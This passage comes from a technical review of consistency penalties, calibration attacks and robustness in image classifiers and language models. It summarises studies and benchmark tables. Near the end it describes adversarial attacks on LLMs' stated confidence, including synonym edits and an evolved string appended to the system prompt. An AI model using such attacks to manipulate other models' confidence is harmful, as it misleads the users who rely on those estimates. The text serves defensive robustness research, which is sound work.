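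Accuracy is 80% in every row. The first two attacks remove all information about which answers to trust, and the third completely reverses the ranking. Real attackers have less control, but the ImageNet attack by Emde and colleagues showed that they can still badly damage calibration.

#### What a consistency penalty could prevent

In principle, a consistency penalty also protects against these attacks. If no perturbation within the budget changes the class probabilities by more than δ in total variation, the highest probability cannot change by more than δ. An attacker can then reverse the order of two predictions only if their confidences differ by less than 2δ. With δ = 0.05, the attack on the two animal photographs would fail because their confidences initially differ by 0.20.

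This protection requires a bound on the worst perturbation, and a training search for perturbations that cause wrong labels may not find the x′ that changes confidence most. For example, suppose a two-class model correctly labels a photograph "cat" with confidence 0.60. One perturbation lowers this to 0.55, and another raises it to 0.95. A search that maximises the loss on the true label selects the first, because the second lowers the loss. A search for the largest KL divergence from the clean output selects the second, which has a divergence of 0.56, compared with about 0.01 for the first.

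#### Defences

Obadinma tested a wide range of adversarial defences and recalibration methods and found that calibration attacks still caused significant errors. Of the two new defences, one adds images from maximum miscalibration attacks to adversarial training, and the other moves low confidence scores into a higher range after training. Raising low scores may counter an under-confidence attack, but a rule that only stretches the scale keeps the predictions in the same order, so it cannot repair a ranking that an attacker has reversed.

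Other defences train on perturbed images that lower confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) searches for the x′ on which the model is least confident but still correct, then uses these images in training. Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*, use two searches. One brings a pair of classes close to a tie, and the other spreads probability across all the classes. On CIFAR-10, their training gave the highest robustness to every under-confidence attack they tried. Against ordinary attacks, it was comparable to or better than adversarial training, with half as many gradient steps.

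Under-confidence attacks, like the entropy-driven search of Pagliardini and colleagues, look for uncertain images instead of confident errors. A model's success against these attacks is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand over-confidence attacks, so it needs to be tested against both.

### What adversarial training already provides

An uncertainty penalty should be credited only with robustness beyond what adversarial training achieves without it. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training already protects uncertainty, so no special defence is needed. They measure an image's uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest predictive entropy an attacker can reach within the budget.

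#### The argument

With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary. An attacker who cannot push an image across the boundary also cannot reach maximum entropy, so robust labels limit under-confidence attacks.

For over-confidence attacks, Ledda and colleagues compare the probabilities that the two kinds of training favour. Let z be the true probability of a class. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs z. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by β. The expected loss for an output α becomes

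−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

which is lowest at α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.90 and β = 0.20, the best output is 0.74, and its entropy is 0.57 instead of 0.33. Adversarial training therefore makes the model less confident on clean images, and an over-confidence attack has further to go before it reaches a given low entropy.

This result concerns the starting point and does not prove that the span gets narrower. If both models can move by β = 0.20 in either direction, the adversarially trained one has a span of 0.46 and the ordinary one 0.61, as the argument suggests. But with z = 0.99 and β = 0.05, the spans are 0.29 and 0.23, so the adversarially trained model is more exposed. The narrowing must come mainly from a smaller β, meaning outputs that move less under attack. A consistency penalty is meant to reduce this movement.

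#### The experiments

Ledda and colleagues attacked 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. They used 8,000 images per dataset and ran PGD for 150 steps in each direction, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Excluding one unreliable result, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 (about 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy for ten classes) and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet (about 20% to 33% of the maximum for a thousand classes).

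The next table covers four of the CIFAR-10 models. The last three columns give a signed calibration error, accuracy minus confidence, so that positive values mean under-confidence. (The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign from its results.)

| Model | Robust accuracy (%) | Average span | Clean | Under-confidence attack | Over-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on the original data | 49.25 | 0.821 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
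| TRADES-style KL penalty, generated data | 67.31 | 0.380 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| DKL penalty, generated data | 67.73 | 0.347 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Small network with stronger augmentation | 52.48 | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Over-confidence attacks made few of the CIFAR-10 models over-confident on average, because most began with confidence far below their accuracy. The model in the last row has the narrowest span of the four, but its confidence on clean images is 0.39 too low. On ImageNet, four of the eight models became over-confident, and one went from almost perfectly balanced (−0.01) to −0.28.

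Across the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable results, the average span has a correlation of about −0.8 with under-confidence on clean images and about −0.4 with robust accuracy. Fourteen models are few, and they differ in many ways, but much of the apparent protection may simply be low confidence.

A model can narrow its span just by shrinking its logits. Suppose an attacker can move the gap between two logits from 1 to 3, which gives a span of 0.39. If every logit is divided by 4, the same attack gives a span of 0.06, although the model makes the same predictions and ranks them in the same order. A model that always outputs equal probabilities has a span of zero.

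#### The limits of the comparison

The study did not run the same attacks on an ordinarily trained model, so it compares robust models only with one another and cannot measure how much adversarial training narrowed the span. The models in the second and third rows of the table were trained with KL penalties, and their spans are less than half that of the model in the first row. But those two models were also trained with generated images and have a different architecture, so the penalty may not be the cause.

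The second and third rows make a better comparison because they share an architecture and the DKL recipe builds on the ordinary KL one. DKL reduced the span by 0.033 but increased under-confidence on clean images by 0.03. It also did no better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes under attack. Ledda and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from ten new classes and attacked the new ones to make the model more confident about them. The AUROC for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.823 to 0.655 with ordinary KL, and from 0.816 to 0.651 with DKL.

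The unreliable result comes from a model with hidden gradients. Its span appeared to be only 0.149, by far the lowest on CIFAR-10, but gradient attacks are known to work poorly against its design. Ledda and colleagues also note that their theory covers two classes and assumes training reaches an equilibrium, and that their experiments measure only entropy, not uncertainty from a lack of training data.

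Other findings are partly consistent with this. *Using Adversarial Training to Improve Uncertainty Quantification* reports that adversarial training made uncertainty a better indicator of errors on both clean and attacked images. However, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to under-confidence attacks. In the table, such an attack more than doubled the calibration error of the model trained on the original data. Adversarial training may well narrow the range but leave much of it open to an attacker.

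An added penalty should therefore produce a narrower span than plain adversarial training with the same architecture, data, augmentation and amount of computation, without making ECE or AUGRC worse on clean images. A useful control is to divide the plain model's logits by a constant chosen so that its average entropy on clean images matches that of the penalised model. If the plain model's span is then just as narrow, the penalty has only lowered confidence. The ranking of answers should be compared separately, because plain adversarial training ranked answers better than TRADES in the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues.

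### Whether stability says more than confidence does

A consistency penalty makes predictions more stable. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) used their Decision Consistency Framework to test whether stability is evidence of trustworthiness. They made six mild changes to each image: a small rotation, more brightness, more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages the share of changes that leave the label the same with one minus the average change in confidence.

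They then compared this score with ordinary confidence, which is the highest class probability on the unchanged image. The table gives the AUROC of each for separating right from wrong answers on clean data.

| Models | Ordinary confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with a retrained final layer | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers with a retrained final layer | 0.891 | 0.855 |
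| Networks trained in full on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen models of mixed design | 0.865 | 0.778 |

Consistency did worse in every group, and computing it took 8 to 15 times as long. Among predictions with at least 0.90 confidence, the share of unchanged labels was no better than chance at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.508.

#### Why the two overlap

The explanation starts with the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. A change to the image can alter the label only if

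margin ≤ √2 × size of the change in the logits

where the size is the Euclidean length of the change. In the first cat example, the clean logits were 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05, so the margin is 1.25 and the logits must move by at least 0.88 to change the label. The clean output already contains the margin. Stability can add information only if the logits of wrong predictions move more than those of right predictions with the same margin. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found almost no such difference: the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

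The inequality also gives a test that needs no labels. Kalita and Singh measured the largest movement under the six changes for a set of calibration images. They certified a new image as stable if its margin exceeded a threshold based on those movements. They set the threshold so that the chance of certifying an image whose label then changes would be at most 5%. The method met this limit in all 84 runs and certified 23.2% of images. Accuracy was 98.9% on certified images and 82.6% on the rest. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, and it covers only these six changes, not a worst-case attack.

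#### Where stability helps

Stability was more informative when the input had already made the model's confidence misleading. Under the four kinds of noise in a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blur was the most useful of the six changes, probably because it removes some of the noise. But the benefit depended on having labelled examples of similar noise. When Kalita and Singh combined consistency with confidence and trained the combination on all the other families of corruption, the gain on noise was only 0.002.

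The difference was larger for attacked images. Under PGD with a budget of 2/255, consistency separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, while ordinary confidence scored 0.37. The score below 0.5 means attacked images usually had higher confidence than clean ones. Changes in the network's internal features did better than either, at 0.91.

An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it, but fewer of the attacks then change the label. Kalita and Singh added a term to the attack that rewarded stability under the six changes. With a budget of 4/255 and a heavy weight on that term, the AUROC for detecting attacked images fell from 0.81 to 0.09, but the share of attacks that changed the label also fell, from 98% to 6%. They tested only one such attack, so a better one might both evade the check and change the label.

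#### What stability misses

Stable predictions can be wrong or badly calibrated. One network, whose final layer had trained for only 50 steps, was right 79.3% of the time but had an average confidence of 0.255. Its consistency score was 0.945, close to the 0.955 of the fully trained version. On a set of retinal scans, one model recognised only 12% of the images showing drusen (deposits under the retina), and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. It missed so many partly because drusen were rare in the training data and common in the test data.

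Kalita and Singh did not train any models with a consistency penalty, so their results do not show whether one improves confidence. They do show why the penalty's success needs to be measured by something other than consistency. A penalised model should score well on consistency because it was trained to, and its remaining errors are likely to be stable. The penalty has helped only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than before, on both clean and attacked inputs.

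| Test | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Longer attacks with more starts and step sizes | Robust accuracy | Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets stronger |
| Over-confidence, under-confidence and maximum miscalibration attacks | ECE and AUGRC with labels unchanged | Either gets much worse while accuracy stays the same |
| Comparison with adversarial training without the penalty | Uncertainty span, plus clean ECE and AUGRC | The span narrows only because confidence is lower |
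| Comparison of stability with ordinary confidence | AUROC for separating right from wrong answers | Consistency rises but errors are no easier to detect |

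## Generalisation to new attacks, corruptions and datasets in image models

A model in use will receive images that its training didn't cover, such as foggy photographs, pictures from a different camera, or images altered by a kind of attack that nobody anticipated. The penalty applies only to perturbed copies of training images, so any improvement on these other inputs must be a side effect.

### The arguments for and against transfer

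A smoother model may also handle corrupted images better, partly because it relies less on fragile features. Suppose cats and dogs differ in outline, which changes many pixels by about 60/255, and in a faint fur texture, which changes them by 4/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reverse the texture but not the outline, so a model whose output must stay steady within that budget has to use the outline. Blur and compression also destroy fine texture, so the model should cope better with both, even if it never saw either in training.

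Resistance to small worst-case changes can also protect against much larger random ones. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at Euclidean distance r, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image towards the boundary by a normally distributed amount with that same standard deviation, so

probability that the label changes = Φ(−r/σ)

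where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 0.05, moving the boundary from 0.05 to 0.10 away cuts this probability from 16% to 2.3%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise has a total length of about 0.05 × √3072 = 2.8, which is 28 times the distance to the boundary. Nearly all of that length lies in directions that don't affect the label. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, suggest a similar mechanism for their finding that training within a Euclidean budget of 0.1 helps against corruptions about ten times that size or more.

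The argument against transfer is that training enforces smoothness only near the training images, and only for the chosen perturbation. Unlike random noise, fog and low contrast change the whole image in a coordinated way. Reducing contrast to a tenth lowers an outline's contrast from 60/255 to 6/255, a difference small enough that the model has learned to ignore it. Training for smoothness could therefore make the model worse on low-contrast images.

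Networks can also adapt narrowly to the perturbations they train on. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that networks memorise specific corruptions and fail on new ones, including new kinds of blur after training on blur. Kireev and colleagues found that a network can even adapt to one strength of a single perturbation. When they trained a network only on images with noise of σ = 0.05, its loss was lowest near that noise level and higher on images with less noise. Adding stronger noise to only half of each batch, and leaving the other half clean, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%.

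A penalty that keeps a model's output steady under a new corruption can leave the model overconfident. If fog lowers accuracy from 95% to 75% while confidence stays at 0.95, the model is overconfident by 0.20. Accuracy under a new shift is therefore not enough to judge the method.

### Unseen attacks

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, compared two attacked copies of an image with each other, instead of comparing an attacked copy with the clean original. One training step runs as follows:

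1. Make two versions of the image with AutoAugment, a collection of random edits such as crops, flips and colour changes.
2. Run a separate 10-step PGD search on each version, with a budget of 8/255.
3. Divide the logits by 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities, and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two outputs.
4. Lower the average cross-entropy on the two attacked versions plus λ times the divergence, with λ = 1 in most experiments.

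The idea is that the wrong class an attack produces contains information about the image. In 77% of successful attacks, the model's answer was the wrong class to which it had given the highest probability on the clean image. If one version of a cat photograph tends towards "dog" under attack, another version should too.

A small network trained on CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment but no penalty had 55.18% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. Matching the network's outputs on two unattacked versions of each image lowered accuracy to 53.11%, while matching them on two attacked versions raised it to 56.38%.

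The next table shows how the full method did against attacks with other limits. It includes adversarial weight perturbation, which has no consistency penalty. All figures are percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, under PGD unless the row names another attack.

| Test | Adversarial training | With weight perturbation | With AutoAugment and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.57 | 80.34 | 86.45 |
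| 8/255 per pixel, as in training | 44.86 | 55.39 | 56.38 |
| The same, AutoAttack | 40.43 | 49.60 | 48.57 |
| Euclidean size 0.59 | 52.56 | 61.39 | 65.81 |
| Euclidean size 1.18 | 25.68 | 36.05 | 36.87 |
| Sum of all changes 7.8 | 45.96 | 56.30 | 58.66 |
| Sum of all changes 15.7 | 36.85 | 48.37 | 50.79 |

The last limit allows an attacker to change 500 of the 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 each, or fewer values by larger amounts. Against the four unseen attacks, the new method gained an average of 12.8 points over plain adversarial training. Weight perturbation gained 10.3 points, about four fifths as much, without a consistency penalty.

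Both methods reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images declines late in training. The baseline's accuracy under PGD peaked at 52.67% and ended at 44.86%. The unseen-attack results all come from fully trained networks, so the gain would probably have been smaller if baseline training had stopped at its peak. For the attack used in training, Tack and colleagues also report each network at its best point. Their method then changed accuracy under AutoAttack by −0.3 to +2.8 points across eight combinations of dataset, network and training method.

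The table also mixes the effect of the penalty with that of AutoAugment, because the baselines used only crops and flips. An ablation separates the two effects, but only for the training attack and for corruptions. Cutout is one component of AutoAugment.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.86 | 24.03 |
| With Cutout | 49.95 | 24.05 |
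| With AutoAugment | 55.18 | 23.38 |
| With AutoAugment and penalty | 56.38 | 22.06 |

The penalty accounts for about a tenth of the gain under attack but two thirds of the smaller gain on corrupted images. It lowered the error for all 19 types of corruption. The improvement against unseen attacks was more striking, but the ablation doesn't show how much the penalty alone contributed to it.

The choice of divergence may not matter much. In the same set-up, *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) reports 56.68% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a different consistency penalty and 56.51% with the Jensen-Shannon penalty. The 56.51% figure matches the one Tack and colleagues published, so it may have been copied from their paper rather than measured in a new training run.

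A second set of experiments used a Euclidean limit in training instead. The method improved 29 of 30 results on unseen attacks, but some gains were negligible. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, accuracy against attacks with a limit on the sum of changes rose by less than 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the model that combined standard adversarial training with the method still had only 3.59% accuracy against attacks with a limit of 16/255 per pixel.

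Tack and colleagues did not measure calibration, but one of their experiments shows that a consistency penalty can damage it. When they used KL divergence instead of Jensen-Shannon in the penalty for a TRADES model, average confidence on clean images fell to 0.37 while accuracy was 82.70%, so the ECE must have been at least 0.45. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.32% without the consistency penalty to 43.25% with it.

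All of these unseen attacks limit the total pixel change by some measure, and PGD is a weaker test than the search that removed most of the apparent gains of confidence-calibrated training. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai et al. (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial transformations and colour changes, at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that was most effective on it.

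### Corruptions without an adversary

AugMix uses a consistency penalty but no attack. It makes two altered copies of each training image. To make a copy, it applies three random chains of one to three edits, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours. It blends the three results with random weights, then blends the mixture with the original. Hendrycks and colleagues left out edits that resemble the test corruptions, such as changes of contrast and brightness. Tack and colleagues did not restrict the AutoAugment edits in their experiments this way, so their corruption test was easier.

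The loss is

L = cross-entropy on x + λ × JS(p, p′, p″)

where p is the output on the original and p′ and p″ are the outputs on the two copies. The divergence equals the entropy of the average output minus the average of the three entropies. It is zero when the outputs agree. If two of them give "cat" a probability of 0.90 and the third gives "dog" 0.90, with 0.05 on each of the other classes, it is 0.42.

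The tests used CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. The results in the table are averages over four network designs. The calibration measure is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, so large gaps count for more than in ECE.

| Training | Error on corrupted images (%) | Calibration error, clean (%) | Calibration error, corrupted (%) |
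|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| AutoAugment, restricted edits | 26.0 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Mixup | 23.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 27.2 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| AugMix | 12.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

AugMix more than halved the error rate and was the only method with low calibration error on both clean and corrupted images. Adversarial training halved the calibration error on corrupted images but nearly doubled it on clean ones. A model with low confidence on all images would show this pattern, because low confidence is appropriate for corrupted images but not for clean ones.

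The improvement was smaller on ImageNet. The corruption score there is a model's error as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an early network. AugMix lowered this score from 80.6 to 68.4 and the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. Its error rate rose as the corruptions became more severe, but its calibration error stayed nearly constant.

An ablation with one network design separates the penalty from the altered images.

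| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random chains of edits | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random chains with penalty | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Blended chains with penalty (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

The penalty reduced error in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. But it accounts for only 12% of AugMix's total improvement on CIFAR-10-C and 22% on CIFAR-100-C, and the rest comes from the variety of the training images. The ablation covers only error rates, so it doesn't show whether the penalty or the variety improved calibration.

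### Small-budget adversarial training

The weak result for adversarial training in the AugMix comparison is partly due to the size of the perturbations. Kireev and colleagues varied the maximum perturbation size and found that the usual 8/255 is too large to improve accuracy on corrupted images. Their CIFAR-10 network classified about 74.6% of corrupted images correctly with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255, and 73.8% at 8/255. At 8/255, the loss of accuracy on clean images outweighs the benefit.

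Calibration on corrupted images also improved at 1/255, with ECE falling from 16.6% to 10.8%. When both models were temperature-scaled on clean images, ECE still fell from 11.3% to 6.7%, so the improvement was not only due to a uniform reduction in confidence. ECE tended to keep falling as the budget grew, even after accuracy had begun to drop. Choosing the budget by ECE alone would therefore select a less accurate model.

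The best budget also depends on the corruption. With a Euclidean limit, it was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. For fog and low contrast, even the smallest budget gave lower accuracy than ordinary training. This is consistent with the argument that models trained for smoothness ignore faint differences, but the experiments don't test that argument.

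Kireev and colleagues then developed relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which perturbs the outputs of several internal layers as well as the image. They combined it with AugMix, with and without the Jensen-Shannon penalty. These comparisons provide the calibration results missing from the original AugMix ablation. ImageNet-100 has a tenth of ImageNet's classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, corrupted ECE (%) | ImageNet-100, corrupted accuracy (%) | ImageNet-100, corrupted ECE (%) |
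|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 16.6 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 82.7 | 10.8 | 47.7 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 83.4 | 10.5 | 48.4 | 9.4 |
| RLAT | 84.1 | 9.9 | 48.8 | 9.1 |
| AugMix without penalty | 86.6 | 6.9 | 52.3 | 7.5 |
| AugMix with penalty | 88.6 | 6.5 | 59.3 | 1.9 |
| AugMix and RLAT without penalty | 88.5 | 4.5 | 54.8 | 4.7 |
| AugMix and RLAT with penalty | 89.6 | 5.4 | 61.1 | 1.8 |

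On ImageNet-100, adding the penalty to AugMix raised accuracy by seven points and cut ECE by about three quarters. This is good evidence that a consistency penalty can improve calibration on corruptions the model has not seen. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty lowered ECE by only 0.4 points. When training also included RLAT, the penalty improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised ECE from 4.5% to 5.4%.

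The last two rows are the closest to adversarial training with an uncertainty penalty, but their calibration results conflict across the two datasets. They are also less well controlled than the AugMix pair above, because Kireev and colleagues tuned the perturbation budget separately for each combination. They chose budgets by accuracy on the test corruptions, though using separate validation corruptions gave the same results.

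Without AugMix, adversarial training helped much less on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, and the per-pixel version made calibration worse. The gains from adversarial training also did not extend to other datasets. The models classified unusual photographs from ImageNet-A and artistic renderings from ImageNet-R, using only the classes that overlap with ImageNet-100. Ordinary training got 5.9% right on ImageNet-A and 33.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 5.5% and 33.2% for adversarial training with a Euclidean limit and 6.3% and 33.1% for RLAT. Both adversarial methods gained about one point on images repainted in the style of other pictures.

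### Robustness across 706 models

Most of these experiments compare a handful of networks, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models in *OODRobustBench*, including 396 trained on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel limit and 56 trained on ImageNet. They shifted the data in 23 ways, using 15 corruptions and eight new datasets (four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). They then attacked the shifted images with the kind of attack used in training, so each model faced the shift and the attack together. They also ran six unseen attacks on ordinary test images.

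For CIFAR-10 models with a per-pixel limit, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points under shifts in the data and by the same amount under unseen attacks. For ImageNet models, the drops were 27 and 22 points respectively. Some shifts caused much larger drops than average, such as fog (30 points) and low contrast (32 points) on CIFAR-10.

#### How well familiar data predict robustness

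For each shift, the benchmark fits a straight line relating models' robust accuracy on familiar data to their robust accuracy under the shift. R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains, was above 0.9 for most shifts in the data, so a model that is more robust than another on familiar images is usually also more robust on shifted ones.

The exceptions include noise, fog, low contrast, ImageNet-A and a set of artistic renderings for CIFAR-10. For these shifts, the relationship weakened further when Li and colleagues left out the worst models, so it is least reliable among the models people would want to use.

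How predictable the result is for an unseen attack depends on how much it resembles the training attack. R² was above 0.7 for larger budgets and for other limits on pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, it was close to zero for an attack that bends the image and for one that limits a perceptual measure of similarity, though an attack that changes colours followed the trend fairly well. The limits that Tack and colleagues used in their experiments are all in the predictable group.

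Even when R² is high, little of an improvement may carry over, because the line can be nearly flat. For ImageNet models under fog, ten extra points of robust accuracy on familiar images came with only about one extra point on foggy ones. Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on familiar data and predicted that, under data shifts, it would reach only 66% for CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel limit and 43% for ImageNet. These ceilings are rough, because the most robust CIFAR-10 model trained with a per-pixel limit had a robust accuracy of 70.7%, far below the assumed 100%.

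#### Models with a penalty

Individual models can depart a long way from the trend. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for five of them.

| Model | Familiar images | Shifted images | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.6 | 31.6 | 26.5 |
| KL penalty, generated data | 67.3 | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| DKL penalty, generated data | 67.7 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| HAT | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
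| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |

The KL and DKL models differ mainly in the form of the penalty. DKL leads by 0.4 points on familiar images, but by only 0.1 on shifted images and 0.2 under unseen attacks. Both models differ much more from TRADES, but that difference also reflects extra data and a different network.

Tests on familiar data alone would not have revealed how two of the methods perform under shift. HAT, a method for improving the balance between accuracy and robustness, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9. Hypersphere embedding, which compares the directions of the network's internal vectors but not their lengths, ranked 70th on familiar data but third overall under shift, almost entirely because of its results on unseen attacks.

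Variation regularisation gives more direct evidence about adding a penalty to adversarial training. It penalises how far the model's internal features can spread as the input moves within the budget. Li and colleagues report the following percentages for a small network on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Adversarial training | With variation regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.4 | 72.9 |
| Robust accuracy, familiar images | 49.4 | 48.9 |
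| Robust accuracy, shifted images | 30.2 | 31.4 |
| Unseen attacks that limit pixel changes | 45.5 | 43.3 |
| Other unseen attacks | 19.1 | 24.8 |

The penalty helped most against the attacks least like the one used in training, which supports the argument for transfer. It also lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points, and the gain on shifted images was only 1.2 points. This comparison uses one network design and does not measure confidence.

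#### Larger models and more data

Extra training data improved robustness both on shifted images and under unseen attacks. Larger networks were also more robust, but their robustness to unseen attacks improved less than expected from their gains on familiar data. The most robust ImageNet model in the benchmark, a large vision transformer, had a robust accuracy of 59.8% on familiar images, 23.6% on shifted images and 29.9% under unseen attacks.

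Robustness to shifted data transfers just as poorly to attacks. CARD-Deck, a leading method for corrupted images, correctly classified 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 images without an attack, but only 1.0% of ordinary test images under attack. Zou and Liu (2023) likewise found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* that existing methods for handling shifted data remain vulnerable to attack. A model therefore needs separate training and separate tests for shifted data and for attacks.

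### Calibration under natural shifts

The 706-model benchmark measures accuracy and robustness but not calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) covers calibration under natural shifts on eight classification tasks from several kinds of imaging. Without correction after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best-calibrated probabilities under shift. Entropy regularisation typically rewards less concentrated predictions. Recent methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily do better than simple corrections after training.

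Those corrections were most reliable when the researchers also fitted them on a small number of unrelated images. A model corrected this way is a more demanding baseline for an uncertainty penalty than an uncorrected model, because correcting a trained network's confidence takes far less computation than adversarial training.

Models fine-tuned from foundation models, which are pretrained on very large collections of images, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Most experiments with consistency penalties on corruptions used small networks trained from scratch, so the penalties may improve calibration less on the models that people now use. UCAT starts from a foundation model, but its results vary widely between datasets. Evidential adversarial training did well on corrupted images, but that result concerns ranking, not calibration.

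The 2025 study also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. In the AugMix experiments, adversarial training showed the same trade-off, but AugMix did not. If a penalty is chosen for its effect on shifted images, it is therefore also worth checking whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy on ordinary ones.

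## Generalisation in language models

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A pixel can change by 8/255, but a small step from the embedding of "good" towards that of "great" does not produce another word. Applying the method to text instead of images therefore requires changes to the search for x′, the perturbation budget and the measure of uncertainty.

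### Perturbing text

One kind of search tries real edits such as typos, synonyms and paraphrases. A 20-word review with five synonyms for each word has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible versions, so the search can test only a tiny share of them. The other kind adds a small continuous change to the embeddings, much as PGD does to pixels. It is faster because it can follow gradients, but the changed embeddings usually don't match any words, so training on them may miss some inputs that people can type.

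Even a small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, such as deleting "not" from "the film was not bad". A consistency penalty on the original and edited sentences would train the model to make a mistake. Automatic similarity scores can filter out such pairs, but any pair the filter wrongly accepts becomes a wrong training target.

### Measuring uncertainty in text

When a language model chooses only between fixed labels, its token probabilities work like the class probabilities of an image classifier. In longer answers, these probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.50 and "It is Paris" with probability 0.45. The entropy over its replies is at least 0.86, although the entropy over the cities it names may be only 0.20.

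Repeated sampling avoids this problem by counting answers instead of wordings. If 19 of 20 replies name Paris, the confidence is 0.95, but each question takes 20 runs. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, as in "Paris, 80%". This works even when the provider does not reveal token probabilities, but the number is generated text and may not match either of the other measures.

A penalty computed on whole replies can protect more than one computed only on the answer. If no perturbation can move the distribution over whole replies by more than δ in total variation, then neither the frequency of an answer nor the average stated confidence can move by more than δ. A penalty computed only on the answer "Paris" does not limit how far a perturbation can move the stated confidence, such as "80%", that follows it.

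Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked stated confidence directly. Some of their attacks find the words in a question that most affect the stated number, then misspell them or replace them with synonyms. Another evolves a string of words that lowers confidence on many questions when appended to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. The attacks reduced average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers as well. Most defences did not help or made matters worse.

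In an ordinary classifier, lowering the highest class probability far enough must change the predicted label. A language model's stated confidence has no such link to its answer, so the model can state a lower number with or without changing the answer. Averaging the stated confidence over several samples did not remove this weakness. Obadinma and Zhu tried only to lower stated confidence, tested models that have since been replaced, and did not run the same attacks on token probabilities. Their results show that stated confidence needs its own test, but not that it is the least robust of the three measures.

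### Entropy on scrambled questions

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied models that answer a question by marking a span of words in a passage. Such models often find the right span even when the text is too scrambled for people to find it. This suggests that they rely on shortcuts, such as matching a few keywords, which may fail on new datasets. Shinoda and colleagues tested whether training the models to assign low confidence to their answers on scrambled text would make them generalise better.

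They used four perturbations: deleting function words such as "the" and "which", deleting the question, shuffling the words within each sentence, and shuffling the sentences. Their loss was

L = cross-entropy on x − Σ λ × predictive entropy on x′

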